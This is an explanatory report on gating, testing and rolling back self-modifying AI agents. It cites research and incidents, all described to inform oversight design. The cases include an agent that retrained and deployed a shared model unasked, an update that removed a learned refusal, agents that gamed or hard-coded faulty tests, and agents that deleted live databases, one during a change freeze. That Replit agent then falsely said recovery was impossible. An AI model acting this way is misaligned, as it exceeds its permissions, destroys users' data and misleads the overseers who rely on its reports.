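In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which includes an experiment where one agent could both make a change and activate it. The company hosted a single open-weights model, one whose weights anyone can download and alter. One instance ran a coding agent, and another ran an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language invented for the experiment, and at first it got none of the held-out test queries right.

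Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the application handle their queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training. The agent concluded that the shared model was causing the problem, trained it further and deployed the new version. That version then ran both the application and every future instance of the agent.

Agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to training tools and the weights, and less likely when there was an obvious fix within the application. Capable models proposed training even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

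Irregular put the weights, the training tools and the means of deployment within the agent's reach. It also chose a language that no model could have known beforehand, which made training a natural remedy. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary repair request can result in a new model, but not how often that would happen at a firm that keeps those three things separate.

Irregular also showed that a model updated in this way could, as a side effect, absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the original source. In another demonstration, the update removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent running on the shared model.

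### Two permissions that do not add up to an approval

A firm might reasonably allow an agent both to train models and to deploy them. These permissions cover kinds of action, while approval of a result covers one specific set of weights and the behaviour that training produced. When the firm grants the permissions, those weights don't exist and the agent hasn't chosen the data that will shape them, so nobody can have judged them, as approval requires.

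The same is true of the contract agent. If it may both edit its tools and restart the search service, it can put version 42 into use without exceeding either permission, even though no one has approved a search that leaves out 300 contracts. The problem is worse when an agent changes a model's weights, because a reviewer has no readable diff and must rely on tests of the finished model. Irregular recommends controls at both points, one on whether changing the model is within the task at all and another on how someone evaluates and approves the resulting model.

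An approval can also go out of date. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that installs a software package gains every ability the package has, so the approved identity and scope no longer describe the running agent. It proposes, as one remedy, tying the agent's credentials to the model's identifier and to hashes of the agent's prompt, tool list and memory. Any change to these then cancels the credentials until someone renews them. If the contract agent's right to send email had depended on the exact configuration of version 41, version 42 could have produced its short list but could not have emailed it to the client.

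This puts a second gate at the point of action, where it can catch changes that never went through the commit path. It would also be tiresome, because an agent that writes memory notes all day would keep losing its credentials. Leaving memory out of the hash would avoid this but let the note about 2015 through. The same source suggests asking for a new approval only after a significant change in capability, which is more workable but requires someone to define "significant".

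### When one approval produces two agents

When a system runs several successors of an agent at once, a gate that reviews each one separately can approve a combination that nobody would have approved as a whole. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that may spend up to 100 units and produces two successors. Each successor passes review and inherits the limit, so together they can spend 200. Permissions can also combine. If one successor may read confidential data and the other may send data to outsiders, together they can leak the confidential data.

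Their remedy is a ledger, outside the agents, that treats authority as a fixed quantity. When an agent splits in two, the successors share its remaining allowance. When one version replaces another, the ledger retires the old version and activates the new one in a single step, because a crash between two separate steps could leave both able to act. Going back to an earlier version doesn't restore any allowance already used.

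Zhu and Wang tested the design by running 32 prepared decisions through two implementations, and all 64 outcomes matched what the rules required. They also reproduced the decisions about a modified tool from the Darwin Gödel Machine. These tests show that the ledger enforces its own rules, but Zhu and Wang expressly do not guarantee that the evaluator was right to approve a candidate.

### Does a gate slow useful adaptation?

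Exo's agents improved themselves during their tasks, and each new executor had to pass the guardian. This result is relevant to the reasonable objection that gates slow an agent's learning by making it wait for permission, when much of the value of self-modification lies in fixing a problem while the work is still going on.

Krentsel and colleagues compared Exo with two other harnesses, Codex and Pi, on long objectives in a copy of the online game RuneScape. They also used three benchmarks to compare Exo with a version of the same starting harness that could not edit itself. AppWorld tests agents on everyday requests across several apps, SREGym on diagnosing faults in running services, and Continual Learning Bench on a sequence of coding issues.

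| Work | Model cost with Exo | Model cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| RuneScape, combat training | $3.71 | $7.26 (Codex), $7.95 (Pi) |
| RuneScape, crafting | $2.99 | $3.90 (Codex), $3.41 (Pi) |
| RuneScape, per quest point | $0.28 | $0.24 (Codex), $0.21 (Pi) |
| AppWorld, per held-out task | $0.141 | $0.359 (no self-editing) |
| SREGym, per held-out incident | $0.584 | $0.892 (no self-editing) |
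| Continual Learning Bench, per issue | $0.436 | $0.507 (no self-editing) |

The savings did not reduce correctness. Both versions passed 96.9% of the held-out AppWorld tasks, resolved every coding issue, and had comparable results on SREGym. The game figures are less certain because the combat and crafting figures come from a single run per harness.

Self-editing costs more at first and saves money later. Ten minutes into the combat objective, Exo had spent about 31 cents, compared with 12 for Codex and 16 for Pi, because it was building a reusable combat tool and changing what the model saw of the history. Pi's total spending passed Exo's after 25 minutes, and Codex's passed Exo's after 86. When Krentsel and colleagues repeated the objective with a new account and let each agent keep what it had learned, Exo's cost fell to $1.92, while Codex cost $6.87 and Pi cost $10.89.

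On quests, however, Exo was the most expensive of the three, because each quest has its own steps, items and places and the agent had little use for the tools it had built. The agent also didn't benefit when it ran on a weak model, GPT-5-mini. It made few edits on AppWorld, never used its new tools on the held-out tasks, and had about the same cost and pass rate as the version without self-editing.

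These results show that an agent can improve quickly with a gate in place. They don't show how much the gate slows improvement, because Krentsel and colleagues never ran Exo without its guardian, and the guardian's default check is about as light as possible. Ouroboros has a much stricter gate and still makes nearly seven commits a day, but we don't know how many of them improved the agent.

The cost of a stricter gate would depend mostly on who does the checking. Self-editing reduced the average bill for a full AppWorld run of 150 tasks, including the learning period, from $57.36 to $32.70. Half an hour of an engineer's time at $50 an hour would use up that saving. The same half hour would be cheap if the firm went on to use the new tools for thousands of tasks, or if a mistake could send a client the wrong list of contracts. While it waits, the agent can keep working with the old version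 and lose only the improvement.

A firm could let a change to how the agent displays its results go live once it passes a build check, but require a person to approve a change to which documents the agent searches. Krentsel and colleagues consider it an open question how to match the effort of checking to the consequences of a change. Whoever sorts changes into minor and serious ones must be outside the agent's control, or the agent could get any change through by calling it minor.

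## What evidence a change should pass before it goes live

Even a gate that the agent can't alter will let bad changes through if its checks are weak, so premise 3, that the gate catches bad changes, depends on the evidence the gate requires. The table lists six kinds of check, roughly in order of how much a pass establishes, and shows how version 42 of the contract agent would do on each. That version's faster search tool leaves out about 300 scanned contracts.

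| Check | What a pass establishes | Version 42 |
|---|---|---|
| It builds | The program can start | Passes |
| It passes tests | It gives the right result in cases that someone wrote down | Passes, unless a test includes a slow scan |
| It does no worse on past cases | Work that used to succeed still succeeds | Fails if a past answer included one of the 300 |
| It does better on unseen tasks | The gain extends beyond the tasks behind the change | Passes if the score rewards speed and few tasks involve scans |
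| It behaves well in limited live use | It works with real users and real data | Passes, unless someone compares its lists with the old tool's |
| A proof covers a stated property | The property holds for every input within the proof's assumptions | Fails if the property is that the tool indexes or reports every contract |

### Building and passing tests

Exo's guardian stops at the first row by default. *User-Guided Evolution* (Dong, Tinnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter gate called SELF, built into the open-source email program Mailspring. A user asks for a change in plain words, and a coding agent edits the program's source code. The agent is changing the program rather than itself, but the gate serves the same purpose.

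After each edit, SELF quickly scans the changed files for risky code patterns. When the agent has finished, SELF checks the types, runs Mailspring's full test suite and returns any errors to the agent, which has up to ten attempts to fix them.

At first, agents kept getting stuck on the scan because Mailspring already contained 184 risky patterns. An agent that edited one of the affected files failed the check for a fault it hadn't introduced and wasn't allowed to fix. Dong and colleagues solved this by having SELF record a baseline of findings in the unmodified code before the agent starts, then count only new findings afterwards.

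A strict check is almost unusable on old code without a baseline, which is a list of existing findings for the check to ignore. But a baseline can hide an old fault that a change makes dangerous. For example, an old function may fail to validate the file names it receives, which is harmless as long as only the program supplies them. If a new tool passes it names from incoming emails, the fault becomes dangerous, but the check may report no new findings.

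Dong and colleagues submitted 28 requests, five of which were deliberately unsafe. SELF rejected those five and ten others that needed changes to protected parts of the program. It activated 12 changes, typically within seven minutes. The checks did catch problems, since 11 of the 12 needed at least one repair before they passed. Two of the 12 were still partly broken in use. One let users choose a notification sound. The sound played in the agent's tests but not in the real program, where a security policy blocked local sound files. The other handled simple text formatting but got tables and task lists wrong.

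In both cases the agent had written tests based on the same assumptions as its code. Tests written by someone else help, and so do tests built from past events, which nobody has to think up.

### Replaying past cases

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* bases its gate on such cases. An evaluator scores the agent's work from 0 to 1 after every turn. If the score stalls at a low level or falls well below its best, and a closer look at the latest step confirms a failure, the harness saves the session and posts a notice. The agent reads the notice and writes itself a plain-language rule to prevent the failure. The rule takes effect at once so that its effect can be measured, but it remains provisional until the evidence supports it.

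Before making a rule permanent, the harness replays, where possible, up to three saved failures and up to two protected cases, which are saved sessions where some aspect of the work went well. The rule passes if it raises the relevant score by at least 0.05 on at least one failure and lowers no score by 0.05 or more on any replayed case. The second condition accounted for more than half of the rejections by replay. A gate that checked only whether the original problem had gone away would have let all of those rules through. One of the rejected rules had cut a task-completion score by 0.60. Nobody knows how many harmful rules still passed, because two protected cases cover very little of what an agent does.

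When a task is impractical to replay, the harness uses a forward trial, which monitors the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes less frequent. This is much weaker evidence than replay, because the three sessions may be easier and the trial doesn't check for damage elsewhere. When the harness has no earlier failure rate, it uses a rate of 100%, so one session in three without the failure is enough to keep the rule. On Terminal-Bench, where replay was impossible, the harness never rejected a rule.

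Over 16 paired runs, covering four models and four sets of tasks, agents proposed 2,306 rules and the harness kept 1,244. The average task score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs. The difference was clearly larger than chance in only two pairs, but 16 results in the same direction are unlikely to be luck. In the largest comparison, on 166 AppWorld tasks, the score was 0.701 without the harness and 0.723 with it. No run let the agent adopt its own rules immediately, without a gate, so the gate's share of the gains is unknown. The harness also cost 1.72 times as much as the plain agent and took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

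Rules that pass one at a time can still do harm together. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the harness began with an advantage of 0.017 and ended with a deficit of 0.016, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted each other or crowded the model's input. This was the clearest decline among five runs with such data, and the chance that at least one of five would show so strong a trend by luck is roughly one in ten. The harness retests the whole set of rules on its saved cases, but it checks for a drop of 0.05 on a single case. This decline was smaller and spread over many tasks.

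### The Darwin Gödel Machine's staged tests

Past cases mostly protect what already works. To find out whether an agent has become better in general, researchers score it on a benchmark, as Zhang and colleagues did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, starting with one. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The modified copy is a new agent, and it faces up to three stages of tests on SWE-bench Verified:

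1. Ten tasks show whether it can still edit code. If it can't, the system discards it.
2. Another 50 tasks give a rough estimate of its ability.
3. If it solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best in the archive, it gets 140 more, for a total of 200.

The stages reserve the expensive tests for agents that might justify the expense. Even so, a run of 80 rounds took about two weeks. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20% for the original. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long outdated, so the improvement matters more than the scores themselves.

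In a second run, on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The improvement was real but about a third smaller than it had looked on those 50 tasks. Such overstatement is typical when someone tries many candidates on the same few tasks and reports the best.

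Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agent from each run on the other benchmark, which had not been used to develop it. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the original agent's score. The agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the original's 20.0%. Some of the improvements therefore carried over to the other benchmark, though much less from Polyglot to SWE-bench.

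The archive also keeps low-scoring versions, so a misleading score does limited damage there. A firm that activates whichever version scores best depends much more on the score being accurate.

### How often a worthless change passes

Most gates that use scores require the new version to win by some margin. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Turing Machines*, state the rule for coding agents that improve a program controlling a simulated robot. If J is the number of successful attempts at a task and ε is the margin, the gate accepts the new version only if

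J(new) ≥ J(old) + ε.

A change has to improve the agent's score by more than the score varies between repeated runs of the same program, and that variation is large on a small set of tasks.

Suppose the contract agent's true pass rate is 50% and a change has no effect on it. On 60 tasks, the standard error of a pass rate (the typical size of its chance error) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √2 times as large, or about 9 points. A gate with a 5-point margin would then accept the change about 29% of the time. The table gives the chance of passing for three kinds of change and two margins.

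| True effect of the change | Passes a 5-point margin | Passes a 15-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 14% | 1% |
| No effect | 29% | 5% |
| 5 points better | 50% | 14% |

A wider margin keeps out most bad changes but also most good ones. The problem is worse if good changes are rare, and Hu and colleagues found that few of the 36 changes they measured individually helped. If one change in ten improves the agent by 5 points and the rest do nothing, the narrower margin lets through about 5 good changes and 26 worthless ones out of every 100 proposals.

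An agent that submits three worthless variants, each compared with a fresh run of the old version, has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. The gate therefore needs to count attempts and require stronger evidence as the count rises.

More tasks are the obvious remedy, but a gate needs a great many. Suppose a firm wants an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point drop, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If the two versions run on separate samples of tasks, each needs about

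2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 tasks.

### Paired runs and fresh tasks

Running both versions on the same tasks reduces this number considerably, because tasks that both pass or both fail no longer add noise. Suppose the new version fails on 10% of all tasks where the old one passed, and passes on another 5% where the old one failed. The net drop is again 5 points, but now about 460 tasks are enough to detect it. If staff asked the contract agent 50 questions a day, they would produce that many in nine or ten days. With only 60 tasks and the same rate of disagreement, a change that made no real difference would clear the 5-point margin about 16% of the time instead of 29%.

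Testing the old and new versions on the same tasks saves fewer runs when the agent is inconsistent. If the same version passes a task on Monday and fails it on Tuesday, some of the disagreement between versions is chance, and the gate may have to run each task several times. Comparing attempts at the same task can also help explain why one version does better. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task to work out which inherited features made one of them succeed.

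Pairing and larger samples don't help if the agent has tuned its changes to the test tasks. In the system built by Hu and colleagues, agents debug on one set of scenes, the gate compares versions on a second, and the final test uses a third that played no part in development. In standard scenes, the success rate was 76.7% on the second set and 74.9% on the third, so there was little overfitting. But in the group of tasks designed to test generalisation, success fell from 77.3% in standard scenes to 54.1% in scenes with new objects, rooms and distractions. A firm that tests only on new tasks of the same kind will therefore learn little about how the agent will perform when the firm's work changes.

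The Darwin Gödel Machine's third stage is only partly fresh by this standard, because 60 of its 200 tasks had already helped select the candidate. A firm could avoid this by scoring only the 140 new tasks. It would also have to replace them from time to time, since every accept-or-reject decision reveals a little about what scores well on them.

Small losses can add up, too. If a gate allows a drop of up to 5 points from the previous version, ten changes in a row could each lose 4 points and still pass, leaving the agent 40 points worse than it started. Comparing every candidate with a fixed older version as well as the latest one prevents this.

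### Releasing a change to a few users first

Some faults appear only in real use, like the silent notification sound in Mailspring. Software companies therefore often give a new version to a small share of users first and extend it to everyone else only if no problems appear. Engineers call this a canary release. SELF similarly makes a change live only for the user who asked for it, and that user can undo it.

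For an agent that answers questions, watching for complaints may not be enough. Suppose the firm gives version 42 to ten of its 200 employees, and the correct answer to a typical question lists ten contracts. Since 300 of the 9,000 contracts are missing, about 29% of answers would omit at least one, assuming the missing contracts are spread evenly. If the firm's employees ask 50 questions a day, these ten would ask about 25 in two working weeks and receive about seven incomplete lists. They would probably not notice, because a list of nine contracts looks as plausible as a list of ten.

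The fault would probably show up within days if the firm also ran the old tool in the background and compared the lists. There is about a 97% chance that the lists would differ at least once in the first ten questions, about four days' worth. The old tool takes forty seconds per question, but nobody would have to wait for it.

A limited release still exposes some users to any fault in the change, so it makes sense to start with users who can tolerate mistakes and to block actions such as sending email during the trial. Where a mistake could damage equipment, a facility may want more checks before any live use. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which discusses the X-ray source at Argonne National Laboratory, recommends that an agent adapt only within approved bounds during an experiment. Any lasting change the agent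 proposes would need evaluation, expert review and approval, as well as a way to undo it if it fails.

### What a good score can leave out

A score covers only what somebody decided to measure. If the contract agent's tests reward speed and correct contracts, a version that also copies confidential clauses into its memory notes could get full marks. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could make such problems worse over successive versions. An agent may also raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which is called objective hacking. In one Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, an agent removed the markers that a test used to detect invented tool calls.

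A score may also leave out how good an agent will be at producing its successors. Zhang and colleagues assume that a better coder is also better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing the measures that guide searches for better agents with the long-run success of each agent's descendants. For measures based on an agent's own benchmark performance, the correlation was only 0.27 to 0.44, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Some mediocre agents had more successful descendants than some high scorers did.

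Their alternative pools the results of an agent and all its descendants:

estimated potential = tests passed by the whole family / tests taken by the whole family.

A measure based on a version's descendants correlated at 0.63 to 0.78 with long-run success. A search guided by this measure found better coding agents than earlier systems did, with less computing time. But a new version has no descendants when it reaches the gate, so the measure can't help decide whether to activate it. The measure is more useful for deciding which existing version the agent should build on next.

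The assumption that an agent good at its task is also good at modifying itself is even weaker when the task isn't coding. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to other kinds of work and lets agents modify the self-improvement procedure itself. A contract-review agent might be excellent at finding penalty clauses but poor at rewriting its search tool, and a test of its answers would measure only the first skill.

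### When an accepted cheat becomes an example

A mistaken approval may also affect what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. Agents had instructions not to write code for particular test inputs and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. Agents that cheated made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

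When working alone, 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Telling agents how the check worked also increased cheating. Among agents with nothing in the record to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told.

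Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents probably treat the acceptance label as a kind of permission, but they can also see in the code a method that passes when every honest attempt fails.

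The habit could carry over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so starting with a clean context removed most of the effect.

Behavior differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. About four fifths of the 20,111 agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the headline percentages describe that model better than agents in general. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test, which gave agents an unusually strong reason to cheat.

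None of these agents modified its own tools, but an agent that does will often read what earlier versions did. If the gate approves a skill that cheats, the skill enters the library marked as approved, and later versions may copy it. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Based on the results, it may also help to keep rejected changes where investigators can read them but the agent doesn't routinely see them, though Vaid has not tested whether removing a rejected cheat from view stops agents from copying it.

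### What a proof can add

A gate's tests check only some of the possible inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them if someone can state precisely what the program should do. Until recently, such proofs took experts years and were impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines.

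Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a proof checker is a small program that rejects any invalid proof, so a model that writes nonsense has to try again. Nobody has to read the proof or trust the model that wrote it. This suits a deployment gate well because the agent can do the difficult work of finding a proof while a simple program outside its control checks it.

The libraries came from a Google project that feeds programs large numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash. Within limits, Claude's proofs guarantee that the programs finish without crashing or misusing memory, though they could still give wrong answers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 specified ways into the code, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Coverage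 of real systems is growing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for an entire Linux program compiled for x86, the processor family in most servers.

The remaining difficulty is mostly in the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a valid proof covers only its own model of the program and the stated property. A proof that version 42 never crashes would be valid but would not reveal the missing contracts. A more useful property would be that every file in the archive ends up either in the index or in a list of errors. Version 42 violates this property, so a gate that required a valid proof of it would have blocked the change. The property has to come from outside the agent, because the agent could choose one that is easy to prove but irrelevant.

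The firm did not need a proof in this case. It could have counted the contracts in the index and in the archive, and found 8,700 in the first and 9,000 in the second. Proofs are more useful where a rare input could do serious damage, such as in the code that enforces permissions or decides which version is active. They are of little use for the many changes written in ordinary language. If the agent rewords its prompt to make the model read penalty clauses more carefully, the firm cannot prove that the new wording works, because careful reading has no formal definition. It has to go back to running both versions and comparing their answers.

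## Undoing a change, and what cannot be undone

Even a good gate will sometimes let a bad change through, and premise 4 is that operators can then undo it. Undoing a change can mean any of four operations, and the table shows what each would involve for the contract agent. Version 42 of that agent left about 300 scanned contracts out of its searches.

| Operation | What the firm would do | Main drawback |
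|---|---|---|
| Reversing one commit | Take out the sixty lines of version 42 and keep every later change | Later changes may rely on those lines |
| Restoring a whole earlier version | Make version 41 active again, with its prompt, tools and memory | The firm loses every improvement since version 41 |
| Restoring data or an environment | Put back yesterday's copy of the archive after the agent damages it | The firm loses whatever staff have added since yesterday |
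| Compensating for an external effect | Send the client a corrected list with the two missing contracts | The client may already have acted on the first list |

Operators can easily roll back one part of a system and assume they have rolled back another. Exo rolls back code, data and environment separately. Replit, whose agent builds apps for customers, saves checkpoints that include an app's files, the conversation, the agent's memory and the database. According to its documentation, however, a rollback restores the database only if the user selects it, and the live database always needs a separate restore. A user who overlooks this could end up running old code on current data.

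A rollback on Replit also restores the conversation to its state at the checkpoint. The agent may then have no record of what went wrong and make the same change again. In Exo, as Krentsel and colleagues describe it, a rollback keeps the history and adds an entry recording the rollback.

### Finding the faulty commit

To reverse the commit that caused a problem, operators first have to find it. Ouroboros made 1,085 commits to its own code in 161 days. Suppose its operators notice that it can no longer read email attachments, which it could do at the start. Testing the versions one by one to find the responsible commit could take more than a thousand tests.

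Git's bisect command can find which of 1,085 commits introduced a fault in at most 11 tests. The operator names one version that works and a later one that fails, and Git selects the version halfway between them for testing. The result shows whether the fault was introduced by that point or later, which rules out about half of the commits, and the operator repeats the step on the rest. The number of candidates falls from 1,085 to at most 543, then 272, and 11 tests are always enough because 2¹¹ is 2,048. Git can run a test script at each step, and the operator can skip versions that won't start.

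A binary search for a faulty commit depends on every test result being correct, because one wrong result discards the half of the commits that contains the faulty one. If a search takes 11 tests and each is right 90% of the time, the chance that all 11 are right is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. Running each test five times and taking the majority result raises the accuracy of each step to about 99% and of the whole search to about 91%, but requires 55 runs.

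That is practical for a fault with a yes-or-no test, such as whether a certain contract appears in a list. A general decline is much harder to trace. Detecting a 5-point drop in the pass rate would take about 460 tasks at each step, even with paired runs, and the test would still miss a real drop one time in five. Over 11 steps, at least one error is likely.

Bisection also assumes that a single commit turned a working agent into a failing one. Suppose commit 300 makes the harness stop any tool after ten seconds, which does no harm because every existing tool finishes sooner. Commit 700 then adds a search tool that takes thirty seconds, and the harness stops it before it finishes. The bisection ends at commit 700, where the fault first appears. An operator who reverses that commit loses a useful tool and keeps the time limit, which will break the next slow tool. If ten commits each lower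 the agent's score by half a point, the bisection ends at whichever one took the score below the operator's threshold, and reversing it recovers only half a point.

A failure may come from something other than a commit, such as a change the provider made to the model or a misleading note the agent wrote in its memory. The old code will then fail too, so it is worth first rerunning the version that is supposed to work. If that version now fails, the operators should look at the parts of the agent that the code history doesn't cover.

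### When later changes depend on the faulty one

Suppose the contract agent made two more changes in the nine days before anyone noticed the missing contracts. Version 43 added a filter that uses the new index to find contracts by date, and version 44 rewrote the stored procedure for penalty questions to use that filter. The firm now reverses only the commit behind version 42.

Git makes this reversal without a warning, because it detects conflicts only where changes overlap in the text, and the two later changes are in other files. The old search tool comes back, but nothing updates the index any more. If the reversal deleted the index, the date filter crashes. If the old index is still on the disk, the filter keeps reading it and leaves out contracts signed since the reversal without reporting an error, so the reversal fixes one silent gap but creates another.

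Restoring all of version 41 avoids this but loses the date filter. The firm could also fix the fault by writing version 45, which would remove the five-second limit, rebuild the index and keep the filter. This gives the best final result, but the new version takes time to write and test.

Reversing only the commit for version 42 would leave the firm running the changes from versions 43 and 44 without those from 42, a combination nobody has tested in use. Version 41 has at least been used to answer real questions. In an emergency, the firm would do better to activate version 41 immediately and prepare version 45 in the meantime.

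A flawed change is harder to undo when more agents descend from the version that contains it. Zhang and colleagues report that a large share of the later agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench descended from version 24. If that version had contained a security hole, repairing it there would have left the hole in every descendant that had inherited the code. An operator could at least use the lineage to identify which agents to check.

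### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained from keeping old versions

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens without an archive. In one arm, the system kept only the latest version that could still edit code, however badly it scored, and always built on it. Another arm kept the archive but always built on the highest-scoring agent. The full system could build on any agent in the archive that didn't already have a perfect score.

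| What the system builds on | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Latest working version only | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best version in the archive | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Any version in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The agent barely improved when it could build only on its latest version. A bad change became the starting point for all later ones, so the weakened agent had to repair itself. Only 32.5% of the agents produced this way could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system.

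In the lineage of the best agent on SWE-bench, the new versions at rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents. Descendants of these weaker versions later outscored every earlier agent. The scores are noisy, so chance may explain part of each drop. Even so, a rule that deleted every version that scored below its parent would have ended this lineage at round 4. A firm can keep such a version for further development without letting it answer customers.

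This is good evidence for keeping old versions, since a system that had discarded them could neither return to a better one nor build on an unpromising one. It is weaker evidence for rollback itself, because the latest-only arm followed a single line of changes while the full system explored many branches. The full system would therefore have had more chances to find a good change even if it had never needed to recover from a bad one.

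The arm that always built on the best version is closer to what a firm does when it rolls back. It beat the latest-only arm by about 17 points on SWE-bench and 16 on Polyglot. But it also selected versions by score, and the latest-only arm did not, so the gain could come from selection as much as from the ability to go back. Nobody has run the cleaner test, which would add one rule to the latest-only arm, a return to the previous version whenever the score clearly falls.

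A full run on SWE-bench also cost more, about $22,000 compared with about $10,000 for a latest-only run. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system, which averaged 40.7% over three runs on Polyglot with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. That variation is far too small to explain the gap between the full system and the latest-only run, which scored 14.0%, though a single latest-only run could have scored low by chance.

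### Old versions that no longer run

A saved version is useful only if it still works after someone restores it. Snapshots of an environment mostly save files. Krentsel and colleagues note that image snapshots from Docker, a common tool for running programs in isolation, omit process memory, the data that running programs are holding at that moment. If the contract agent was halfway through indexing the archive when the snapshot was taken, restoring it brings back the files the agent had written but not the running job, and someone has to work out where to resume.

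These snapshots also omit source files stored on the host machine and mounted in the sandbox. Restoring the sandbox can therefore leave newer code in place, which is a good reason to check every component's hash after a rollback.

An old version can also depend on something that has since disappeared. Under an earlier system at Replit, an app copied from another app used the same database as the original. The company shut these shared databases down on 8 June 2026. Anyone who now restores an older version of such an app gets the right code, but that code needs a database that no longer exists. A firm that rents its model has the same problem when the provider retires that model. If the firm runs an old version of its agent with a newer model, the combination needs testing like any other new version.

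Firms can reduce this risk by storing copies of the software libraries they use and occasionally restoring an old version as a drill, but they cannot keep a copy of a model they rent.

### Effects outside the system

At 50 questions a day, about 130 of the contract agent's lists from those nine days were incomplete. Restoring version 41 doesn't correct them. Someone has to find them, rerun the searches and contact everyone who relied on them.

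How well such compensation works depends on the effect. A firm can usually refund a mistaken charge in full. If the agent has disclosed a password, the firm can change it so that the disclosed one no longer works. But if the agent has sent a confidential clause to a competitor, the firm cannot make the competitor forget it. A corrected email helps only if it arrives before the client acts on the first one.

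Deletion is permanent only if no copy survives, and the people affected may not know whether one does. Two well-documented deletions by AI agents show how much this can matter. Neither agent was modifying its own tools at the time, but rolling back an agent does not repair this kind of damage.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. During a declared freeze on all changes, the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr counted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles among the losses. Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything, but nothing outside the agent enforced the freeze.

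The agent then falsely wrote that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that "the rollback did work", although Fortune (2025) described the recovery as manual. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation stated that a rollback covered database changes. Neon, which hosted these databases, typically kept their history for up to seven days.

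SaaStr calls the statement a deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. The agent may simply have produced a plausible answer without any information. Either way, an operator who believed it could have given up while the data was still available and let the seven days run out. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing more about such systems, he would have challenged the claim. Operators need to find out what they can restore by checking the storage system or asking its provider, never by asking the agent that caused the damage.

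Before the deletion, development and live use shared a single database. Soon afterward, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate them automatically, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Under Replit's current rules, the agent can't modify the live database, though for most apps it can read a copy. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database reach the live one only when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags any that could remove data, and the user has to approve them.

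### PocketOS, April 2026

The live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, was deleted on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. Information Age reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held both the live database and its latest backups, and the newest backup stored anywhere else was three months old.

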